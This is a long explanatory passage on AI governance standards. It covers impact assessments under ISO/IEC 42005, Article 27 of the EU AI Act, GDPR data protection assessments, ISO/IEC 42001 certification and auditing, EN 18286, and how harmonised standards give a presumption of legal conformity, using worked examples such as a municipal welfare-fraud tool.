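A supplier could truthfully advertise this tool as 95% accurate, because it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly, although a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. To see the problem, an assessor has to multiply the error rate under "model" by the number of honest claims, which follows from the entries under "data" and "deployment environment". None of the headings requires this calculation, so an assessor could complete them all and still miss the problem.

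The tool produces the 4,950 false flags when it works as specified, so they do not belong under "failures" either. An assessor who looked for harm only in malfunctions and misuse would miss them all.

Under the heading on directly affected parties, the municipality should ask who these people are. Suppose that 19,800 of the honest claims come from people with irregular incomes, and the tool flags 15% of these but only 2.5% of the rest. That gives 2,970 false flags among people with irregular incomes and 1,980 among everyone else. The first group makes a fifth of the honest claims but receives three-fifths of the false flags.

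The last heading, measures, is where the municipality can compare the tool with a stricter setting that flags 70% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest ones, if each detected fraud saves €2,000 and each review costs €80.

| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 900 | 700 |
| Honest claims flagged | 4,950 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 41% |
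| Savings minus cost of reviews | €1,332,000 | €1,264,800 |

The stricter setting costs the municipality €67,200 a year, or about €17 for each of the 3,960 honest claimants it spares an investigation. A finance department that saw only the bottom row would choose the original setting.

### Thresholds and the link to risk management

Sensitive and restricted uses need more scrutiny than others. The final draft defines a sensitive use as one that can have a significant adverse impact on people or societies, and a restricted use as one constrained by laws, internal policies or contracts. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains that organisations should set criteria for recognising such uses and decide who must approve them.

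For instance, the municipality could classify every tool that can interrupt a payment as sensitive and require the head of social services to approve it. It could classify the use of claimants' nationality as restricted and send any proposal involving it to its lawyers. It might also require a council vote on any tool that leads to investigations of more than 1,000 honest people a year. The fraud tool would then need a vote at the original setting but not at the stricter one. With a limit of 5,000, neither setting would require a vote. Because the municipality chooses the limit, it should do so before it knows the tool's figures.

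According to the published introduction, risk managers incorporate the effects on individuals and societies into the organisation's overall risk assessment. An annex explains how to use 42005 with the risk guidance in ISO/IEC 23894. For the municipality, the 4,950 false flags would go into the risk register next to the financial risk of legal claims. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, requires an impact assessment, and 42005 advises on how to carry one out.

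Because ISO/IEC 42005 is only guidance, a supplier that advertises its fraud-detection tool as "compliant with ISO/IEC 42005" may have written anything from a one-page form to a forty-page study. The buyer should use the contract to require the assessment itself, including its date, the approver's name and the figures supporting the stated harms.

### Two assessments that the law requires

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment when planned processing of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. The municipality would probably need both, because its tool profiles claimants on a large scale and helps decide who keeps a public benefit.

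| | ISO/IEC 42005 | AI Act, Article 27 | GDPR, Article 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Any organisation that chooses to | Public bodies and private providers of public services, for most listed high-risk uses; any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance | The controller, who decides why and how to process the data |
| When | Throughout the life cycle, on the organisation's own timetable | Before first use, with updates when the deployer considers that something has changed | Before the processing starts, with a review when the risk changes |
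| What it covers | Benefits and harms to individuals, groups and societies | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; who is affected; risks of harm; human oversight; what happens if harm occurs, including complaints | The processing and its purpose, whether it is necessary and proportionate, risks to people, and safeguards |
| Whom to notify | Nobody | The market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally | Nobody as a rule, but the controller must consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains |
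| Sanction | None | Penalties under national law | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover; member states decide whether to fine public bodies |

The penalty for breaching Article 27 is less certain than for most duties in the Act. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 99 lists the duties that carry the Act's multimillion-euro fines. The list includes the deployer's general duties in Article 26 but omits Article 27, so the penalty depends largely on what each member state sets.

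Private companies can fall under Article 27 too. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where they may provide public services. If the municipality paid a company to process its claims with the fraud tool, the company could need its own assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* allows a deployer to rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, or on one by the provider. The provider's assessment would rarely be enough for the municipality, because the provider doesn't know how many people there claim benefits or that payments stop during a review.

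A completed 42005 assessment would supply much of what Article 27 requires, including the affected groups and the harms. It has no separate headings for human oversight or complaint procedures, so the municipality would have to add them. It also would not replace the data protection assessment. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form that combines the two legal assessments, has sections on the legal basis for the processing, data minimisation, storage limits and the right to erasure. A team concerned only with false flags would have little reason to consider these topics.

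### What changed in 2026

The EU amended Article 27 through Regulation 2026/1744, which was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the original paragraph 4, if a data protection assessment already met some of the same obligations, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" it. The new version, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets deployers refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment.

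The change saves the municipality from describing its claimants twice, but the municipality must still complete a fundamental rights assessment with all the same required contents. Deployers may copy too much, since an analysis of whether the municipality stores claimants' data securely is little help in judging whether the tool discriminates against them.

The duty applies from 2 December 2027, together with the other rules for listed high-risk uses. Systems already on the market by then have a grace period as long as their design does not change significantly. Under the 2024 text, this period ended in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A municipality that buys its fraud tool in 2027 may therefore have no duty under Article 27 for several years, although the GDPR already applies.

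The Act also requires the Commission's AI Office to provide a template. The template is still a draft, which the Commission published on 16 November 2026 and has opened for comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and plans to test it with deployers on their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers will have to use the final version, which will also be available as an online tool. Municipalities that start now can organise their work by the list in Article 27(1), because the draft follows the same structure.

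### Do assessments ever stop a project?

Critics of impact assessments object that the organisation that wants a system also describes its harms, sets the thresholds and approves it. Canada has one of the longest-running public schemes. Its federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before deploying an automated decision system. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as having a human make the final decision, but even the highest score does not require the department to abandon the system.

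Departments also get credit for safeguards they have only planned. In the 2023 version, a department that scored at least 80% for its planned safeguards could deduct 15% from its impact score. A raw score of 80% would then drop to 68%, which moved the system from level IV to level III. The department's deputy head could approve a level III system, whereas a level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

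Many tools may never be assessed. In 2024 a register compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University listed about 300 automated tools in the Canadian government, but departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. The directive does not cover all of these tools, since some make no decisions about people, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the scheme misses some systems it should cover.

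None of this shows how often assessments stop projects. Departments don't have to publish the results until a system is about to go into use, so a project dropped after a bad first assessment may leave no public trace. The published assessments also don't show which designs departments changed because of the questions. The criticism is plausible, but researchers would need records of abandoned and altered projects to confirm it.

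Defenders of impact assessments can reply that a written assessment gives outsiders something to challenge. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about live facial recognition in Wales, the Court of Appeal ruled against the police partly because their data protection impact assessment was deficient. The police had written it on the basis that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life. Without a duty to write the assessment, the claimant could not have made this argument.

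Amsterdam stopped a project much like the municipality's, a model called Smart Check that was developed to select welfare applications for investigation. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw described in 2025 how the city found that the model was biased against applicants with a migration background, corrected that bias, and then tried the model on real applications. New biases appeared against other groups, and the city abandoned the model. The city had measured results that could count against the project, and its officials were willing to act on them. A questionnaire about intentions would probably not have revealed the second set of biases.

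Under the GDPR, a controller that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority, which can prohibit the processing. Article 27 of the AI Act requires the deployer to notify an authority of the assessment's results, but the deployer does not have to wait for an answer. The municipality can make up for this by setting a condition in advance, for example that it will not use the tool unless at least one flag in three is right. The original setting, with 15% of flags right, would fail. The stricter setting would pass only if a trial on real claims confirmed that 41% of its flags are right.

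## Management systems, audits and certificates

Management system standards set requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities, records and internal checks, so that it carries out risk and impact assessments routinely. They are meant to prevent cases such as a municipality deciding to assess every AI tool before using it, then skipping the assessment when a project runs late. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the management system standard for AI, and certifiers can use it to audit any organisation that builds or uses AI. CEN approved it without changes as a European standard in March 2026, and national bodies such as Slovenia's SIST had until September to adopt it.

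### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the final draft of the standard, applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements and have the same numbers and titles as those in ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, so a company can run one system for all three. The example in the table is a company that sells software for marking school essays.

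| Clause | What the organisation must do | Essay-marking company |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Determine its role, the interested parties and the system's scope | Includes the marking software but not the office chatbot |
| 5 Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Names a manager who reports to the board |
| 6 Planning | Set risk criteria, objectives and methods of assessment | Limits how far the software's marks may differ from teachers' marks |
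| 7 Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | Trains developers to test for bias |
| 8 Operation | Carry out the assessments and treat the risks | Assesses each new version |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitor, audit internally and review results | Finds that two versions went out without an assessment |
| 10 Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | Blocks any release that has no signed assessment |

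Clause 6 requires the organisation to decide how it will carry out risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, and clause 8 requires it to do so at planned intervals and when something significant changes. An auditor can therefore fail an organisation that has a good method on paper but has not used it since last year.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines an impact assessment as a process by which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts on individuals, groups and societies. "Addresses" is stronger than the wording in ISO/IEC 42005, under which organisations only consider impacts, but it still sets no limit on the harm that may remain. The organisation must take the results into account in its risk assessment, though it also sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

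#### The controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls, meaning measures that maintain or modify a risk. Annex B has guidance on implementing each one.

| Group | Number of controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | AI policy and its review |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles; a way for staff to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computers and staff |
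| Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals and on society |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Verification and validation; event logs |
| Data | 5 | Quality and provenance |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation; communication of incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keeping to the intended use |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Suppliers; division of responsibilities |

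Human oversight and controllability do not appear in any of the 38 control headings in ISO/IEC 42001, although the guidance on responsible use briefly addresses oversight. Certification against the standard is therefore indirect evidence that somebody can stop a system.

An organisation only has to adopt the controls it needs to address its risks. It compares these with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing, and records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each one. The essay-marking company could leave out the control on suppliers if it builds everything itself. If it left out event logs because storage is expensive, an auditor should object, since nobody could reconstruct why a pupil got a low mark.

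Organisations can also add their own controls. Two certified companies may therefore have quite different safeguards. Their certificates will look much the same, so a buyer who wants to compare the safeguards needs both statements of applicability.

### From application to certificate

A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier, because ISO and IEC do not certify anyone. The certifier works under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It agrees on the scope with the company and calculates how much time the audit needs.

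The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the main documents and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to see whether the management system works as documented. At the essay-marking company, the auditors would check in stage 1 that a procedure for impact assessments exists, and in stage 2 whether developers followed it for the latest version of its software.

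If the auditors find a major nonconformity, such as having done no internal audits, the company has to correct it before the certifier can issue a certificate. For a minor one, the company only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

A certificate lasts three years. Before it expires, a recertification audit covers the whole management system again. In each calendar year without a recertification audit, the certifier carries out at least one surveillance audit, which usually covers only part of the system. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if serious problems appear during the three years.

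Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, check the certifiers. For this check, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, mainly on what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit must take. An auditor trained only in information security can confirm that a company ran a bias test, but may be unable to tell whether the test suits the model. Certifiers can sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should check who accredited the certifier and for which standard.

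The number of valid 42001 certificates is hard to establish because ISO doesn't issue certificates and relies on certifiers' reports for its annual survey. The survey's count for ISO/IEC 27001 fell from about 71,500 certificates in 2022 to about 48,700 in 2023, mainly because certifiers in China reported fewer. Any count of 42001 certificates would need caution because changes in reporting could affect it too.

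### What a certificate proves

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, announced an accredited 42001 certificate in November 2024, before 42006 existed. Schellman, an American audit firm, issued the certificate, which covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models from several developers; Amazon Q Business, an assistant for companies; Textract, which reads documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. It did not cover Rekognition, Amazon's service for analysing images and faces.

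A customer who read only "Amazon is ISO 42001 certified" could easily have assumed that the certificate covered face analysis. Scopes can change at later audits, so customers need the current certificate. For Bedrock, the certificate covers how Amazon manages the service, not how another company trained a model that customers use through it.

Within its scope, an accredited certificate is good evidence that an outside auditor found a working management system at the time of the audit. It is weaker evidence about any particular AI system, because auditors work from samples. Suppose a company has 200 AI systems, 20 of which lack an impact assessment, and the auditor draws ten files at random. The chance that all ten are in order is:

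*(180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) × … × (171 ÷ 191) = 34%*

An auditor who sampled systems at random would miss the problem about one time in three. A good auditor would pick the riskiest systems instead, which helps if any of those systems lack assessments.

A certificate also does not show how well a system performs. The essay-marking company can have complete records of a test in which its software gave dyslexic pupils lower marks than teachers did. If the gap is within the company's own limit, and the company followed the proper procedure in setting that limit, the auditor may have no grounds to object.

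Technical assessments can find problems that an audit of processes misses. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to assess software that recognises emotions from faces, built for an art installation. The first version lacked the data on race and age needed to judge whether it was fair. Testing then revealed other problems, including inconsistent performance, and the team built a more accurate version. They assessed their own system, on only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, so their results give little evidence of how strict an outside assessor would be. But they had to measure the model's errors, whereas an audit against 42001 does not require anyone to repeat such measurements. They also note that a 42001 certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the AI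 Act.

### Do certified organisations perform better?

The first 42001 certificates date from 2024 and come up for renewal in 2027, so it is too early to measure their long-term effects. Older management standards offer more evidence, but simply comparing certified and uncertified firms is misleading because well-run firms may be more likely to seek certification.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched Californian firms that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that had not, nearly 1,000 companies in all. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Matching cannot account for differences that the data do not show, such as unusually ambitious managers.

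Certification can also help a firm without improving its work. In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Terlaak and King followed American manufacturing sites over 11 years. Sites grew faster after certification, but operational improvements did not explain the growth. It was larger where buyers found it hard to get information about suppliers, so the certificates apparently attracted customers by signalling quality. AI buyers can also rarely inspect a developer's processes, so a 42001 certificate could well be profitable even if those processes don't improve.

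*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, spent less time out of compliance with government rules. This is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, but the facilities were already subject to government inspection and could be penalised for violations. A management system may work best when it helps an organisation avoid penalties that a regulator would otherwise impose.

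The most useful outcome to measure in studies of ISO/IEC 27001 would be the number of security breaches. However, firms do not always detect or disclose breaches, and a certified firm could look worse because it detects more of them. Studies of AI incidents will have the same problem.

#### Symbolic adoption

Some firms obtain a certificate without changing much about how they work. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed 170 firms in China and found that certified firms differed in how seriously they implemented ISO 9000. Implementation depended on what customers wanted, how closely they monitored the firm and whether they were likely to punish it for failures.

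If firms take a standard seriously because of customer pressure, symbolic adoption is likely to be more common in AI than in manufacturing, except where the buyers are large and technically capable. A car manufacturer can inspect the parts it buys and change suppliers, but a school that buys essay-marking software would need teachers to re-mark hundreds of essays to find a moderate bias, and the pupils harmed by that bias are not the customers.

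#### Auditors paid by the audited

Certifiers depend on fees from the companies they audit, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes as a potential threat to impartiality. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to hire and pay an environmental auditor. The experiment randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the other group, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors were also paid for accuracy.

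Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a violating plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of payment.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found a similar pattern in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, which analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit and when the individual auditor had visited the factory before. The study was observational, so factories that paid for their own audits might have had better working conditions. The finding on repeat visits nevertheless suggests that certifiers should rotate surveillance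 auditors.

These results on auditors' incentives apply to AI better than the results on firms' growth do, because a 42001 client also chooses and pays its certifier. Accredited certifiers may be more careful than the auditors in Gujarat, since accreditation bodies supervise them. However, their work is harder to check, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether an impact assessment is adequate, while an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the numbers. Accreditation bodies could at least have a second team, paid from a common fund, repeat a random sample of 42001 audits and rerun the tests that can be rerun.

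AI systems also change faster than most factories, and a developer may release several models between two surveillance audits. The auditors may then find that the systems they examined a year earlier are no longer in use.

### Article 17 and EN 18286

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. The European Commission's *Article 17* gives its purpose as ensuring regulatory compliance. The system must cover 13 aspects, implemented in proportion to the provider's size. The table groups these aspects and compares them with 42001 and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the October 2025 draft of EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC changed some clauses before publishing the final standard.

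| Aspect in Article 17(1) | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for regulatory compliance (a) | None; legal requirements are part of the context in clause 4 | 4.4 |
| Design, development and testing (b to d) | Life cycle controls | 8.3, 8.4 |
| Technical specifications and standards applied (e) | None | 4.4.3 |
| Data management (f) | Data controls | 8.5 |
| Risk management under Article 9 (g) | Clauses 6 and 8, with another definition of risk | 8.1 |
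| Monitoring after sale (h) | Control on operation and monitoring | 9.4 |
| Reporting serious incidents (i) | Control on communication of incidents | 9.5 |
| Communication with authorities and others (j) | Clause 7.4, in general terms | 7.3 |
| Record-keeping (k) | Clause 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Resources, including security of supply (l) | Clause 7.1; controls on resources and suppliers | 7.1, 9.2 |
| Accountability of management and staff (m) | Clause 5.3 | 5.3 |

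Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) make a similar comparison in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* and find nothing in 42001 on reporting serious incidents. They work for BSI, which sells certification and so has an interest in a second standard, and they overlook 42001's control on communicating incidents. But that control is a poor substitute for the legal duty. If the essay-marking company discovered that its software discriminated against dyslexic pupils, it could meet the control by informing the schools, but Article 73 might also require it to report the discovery to the market surveillance authority, generally within 15 days.

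#### Why the EU wanted another standard

According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, ISO/IEC 42001 stayed out of the harmonisation process because the Commission's AI Office had signalled in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the AI Act. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and since 14 October it has carried a presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers.

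An annex could have added the topics missing from ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard also leaves too much to the provider's discretion. Smith explains that a standard supporting the Act may not leave arbitrary choices to the provider, such as which controls to select from a list. Under 42001, the statement of applicability lets an organisation exclude controls if it justifies doing so. This makes the standard flexible enough for both a bank and a school, but unsuitable for Article 17, because a provider must monitor a high-risk system after sale regardless of any justification it gives for not doing so.

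| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers, mainly of high-risk systems |
| What the auditor examines | How the organisation manages AI | How the provider keeps a defined set of AI systems compliant |
| Main aim | Responsible AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Risk | Effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Probability and severity of harm |
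| Safeguards | Selected and justified by the organisation | Required wherever the law applies |

The draft of EN 18286 also defines quality unusually, as characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements. A note explains that this differs from ISO 9001, which includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, the essay-marking software could be of high quality if it complied with the Act but took a week to mark a class's essays, even though teachers would hate it. The narrower definition benefits pupils, because the provider cannot offset a violation of their rights by satisfying schools. Guidance on consulting people whose fundamental rights a system may affect appears only in an informative annex.

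EN 18286 covers the provider's processes and leaves the requirements for the AI system itself to other standards, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it announces that "This standard changes everything". Under the draft, a provider can meet each of the system requirements by using harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards or its own technical solutions. The harmonised standards on risk management and human oversight are still unpublished, so the essay-marking company would have to choose and document something else for both. Following EN 18286 would show that the company had a strategy for human oversight, but not that teachers could catch the software's errors.

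#### Using both standards

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has already done some of the work needed for legal compliance. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the standard and the legal requirements as high for management responsibility, planning, support, documents and internal review. They find the largest gaps in work on individual systems, such as technical documentation, testing, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The essay-marking company could keep its policy, training and internal audits, and add a file of evidence for each high-risk product.

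For companies without high-risk systems, ISO/IEC 42001 is a more natural choice than EN 18286, although EN 18286 may also attract them because it appears stricter. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could assess about 47% of EN 18286's clauses at such a company without changes and another 37% after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16%, including much of the compliance strategy, would be empty because the legal duties behind them would not apply. An EN 18286 certificate would therefore be little evidence of such a company's legal compliance.

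The Act does not require a certificate for either standard. Most providers of high-risk systems check their own quality management system as part of a self-assessment. For some biometric systems, a notified body (an assessor designated under the Act) examines it instead. Annex VII of the Act also makes the approved quality management system subject to surveillance, similar to the yearly visits under ISO/IEC 42001. Notified bodies, too, are paid by the providers they assess.

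AESIA's December 2025 guideline on quality management gives Spanish companies the wrong number for the standard. It lists prEN 18228, which is the draft on risk management.

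## How a European standard gives a presumption of legal conformity

CEN has adopted both ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as European standards, but only EN 18286 has completed the procedure that gives a standard legal force under the AI Act. The procedure starts when the European Commission requests a standard to support a law. A European standard written in response is called a harmonised standard. The procedure ends when the standard is cited in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. From then on, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

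### From request to citation

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. It replaced that request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025, C(2025) 3871), which set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's research service.

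The request covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. For most of these, the standards must cover every element of the corresponding article of the Act. Where applicable, they must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". Technical documentation (Article 11) has no separate standard, so CEN and CENELEC have to cover it in the others, particularly the one on quality management.

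Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors". They don't draft anything, but they can point out a conflict with the Act while it is still easy to correct.

Each harmonised standard needs an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses with the articles of the law. In the standard on human oversight, for example, one line might match the clause on safe state transition with Article 14(4)(e), on stopping the system. The annex must also list the relevant legal requirements that the standard does not cover. If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails. A clause that only refers to another standard cannot be counted as covering a legal requirement, so JTC 21 cannot give an ISO/IEC text legal force just by referring to it.

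National standards bodies then run a public enquiry on the draft. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The national bodies vote on the draft and, under the normal procedure, vote again on the corrected text in a Formal Vote. If the text passes, they must all publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

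A European standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it. The Commission first assesses whether the standard accurately reflects the law, and it can refuse to cite the standard or exclude parts of it. EN 18286 was adopted in July 2026 but gained its presumption only in October, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced on 23 July that the standard was "providing presumption of conformity", almost three months too early. Providers should check the Official Journal rather than rely on announcements from organisations that sell standards.

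### What the presumption covers

Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard, or to part of one, is presumed to meet the legal requirements, but only those that the standard or part covers. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities.

Suppose an authority suspects that a company's CV-screening software rejects qualified disabled applicants. The company has to show that the methods it chose satisfy Article 9, unless it can show that it followed a cited standard on risk management. If it can, the authority has to prove that the system still breaches the Act, which it could do by testing the software on matched applications. The authority could also show that the company skipped a clause of the standard, and the company would then lose the presumption for whatever that clause covers.

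The presumption is rebuttable, so it was misleading for the Commission to write, in a reply that the European Ombudsman published, that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Under Article 79, an authority can act against a system whose non-compliance results from shortcomings in the standard. Article 82 lets it order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. A member state or the European Parliament can also object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

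Other laws still apply in full. Complying with a cited standard on data governance would not show that the CV-screening company has a legal basis for processing applicants' data under the GDPR, and complying with one on risk management would not be a defence to a claim under equality law. Employers that use the software also still have their own duties under Article 26 of the AI Act.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes two exceptions to this separation. First, systems that fulfil certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The second exception covers machinery, which the regulation moved out of the AI Act's main regime. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the manufacturer of a high-risk warehouse robot, for example, can use standards cited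 under the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity with the machinery rules.

There is some doubt about whether the presumption covers Article 17, the subject of EN 18286. Article 40(1) links the presumption for high-risk systems to Section 2 of Chapter III of the Act, which ends with Article 15, but Article 17 is in Section 3. Regulation 2026/1744 left this paragraph unchanged but added a sentence elsewhere in Article 40 that refers to a presumption for both sections. A court would probably accept the presumption for Article 17, since the legislature evidently assumed it could apply there and the Commission requested and cited a standard for this purpose.

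### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies reject its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that do not follow the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. This applies only if no suitable standard is cited in the Official Journal and none is expected to be cited "within a reasonable period".

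Since September 2025, the Commission has been able to point to a missed deadline. The condition about a reasonable period is harder to meet because CEN and CENELEC keep publishing forecast dates, which the Commission would have to argue are too late or not credible. Regulation 2026/1744 lists the "delayed availability" of both standards and common specifications among its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

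Common specifications give the same presumption as harmonised standards, but a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Article 40 contains no such duty for a provider that doesn't follow a harmonised standard, although the provider still has to show that it meets the law. If the Official Journal later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specifications.

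### Self-assessment or a notified body

Article 43 sets out who checks a high-risk system before it goes on the market. Standards affect the answer for some systems only.

| System | Provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full | Provider has not |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III, such as remote identification | Provider chooses between self-assessment and a notified body | Notified body |
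| Other uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Products under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices | Procedure in the product law, including any option to avoid outside assessment | Procedure in the product law, without an option that depends on standards |

The CV-screening company can therefore assess its own software even if it follows no standard. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. No outsider has to examine the software first, so a presumption of conformity would help the company mainly if an authority investigated it later or a customer asked for evidence.

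By contrast, a company that sells remote biometric identification would have to use a notified body under the current list, because no cited standard yet covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. If this is still the case when the rules start to apply, the delay will have made the procedure stricter for biometric systems and left it unchanged for recruitment software.

Regulation 2026/1744 clarifies that an AI component does not by itself require a product's manufacturer to get an outside assessment. For example, if the toy safety rules let a manufacturer assess a toy itself because it has followed the toy standards, it can still do so when the toy contains high-risk AI. However, it must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements in Section 2. Notified bodies that already assess such products can assess the AI in them for now, but must apply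 for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### How an ISO/IEC text can enter the route

Agreements between European and international bodies, such as the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, allow CEN to adopt an international standard unchanged. An adopted text has "EN" before its number. Besides the standards on vocabulary, risk, transparency and management systems, CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for systems that use machine learning, and TR 24027, on bias, according to AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev* lists a project to adopt the quality model for AI systems.

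None of these texts gives a presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited them in the Official Journal under the AI Act. To give one, an international text would need an Annex ZA, and the Commission would have to find that its clauses satisfy the Act. The Commission's request allows harmonised standards to be based fully or partly on ISO or IEC standards if they are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements. If only part of an international text is compatible, JTC 21 can reuse that part and write the rest.

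JTC 21 mostly chose to write its own texts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (September 2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC. The existing international texts had the obstacles already described. ISO/IEC 23894 defines risk differently from the Act, whose definition the request expressly requires. The controls in 42001 are optional, 42105 offers only guidance, and 12792 sets no minimum disclosures.

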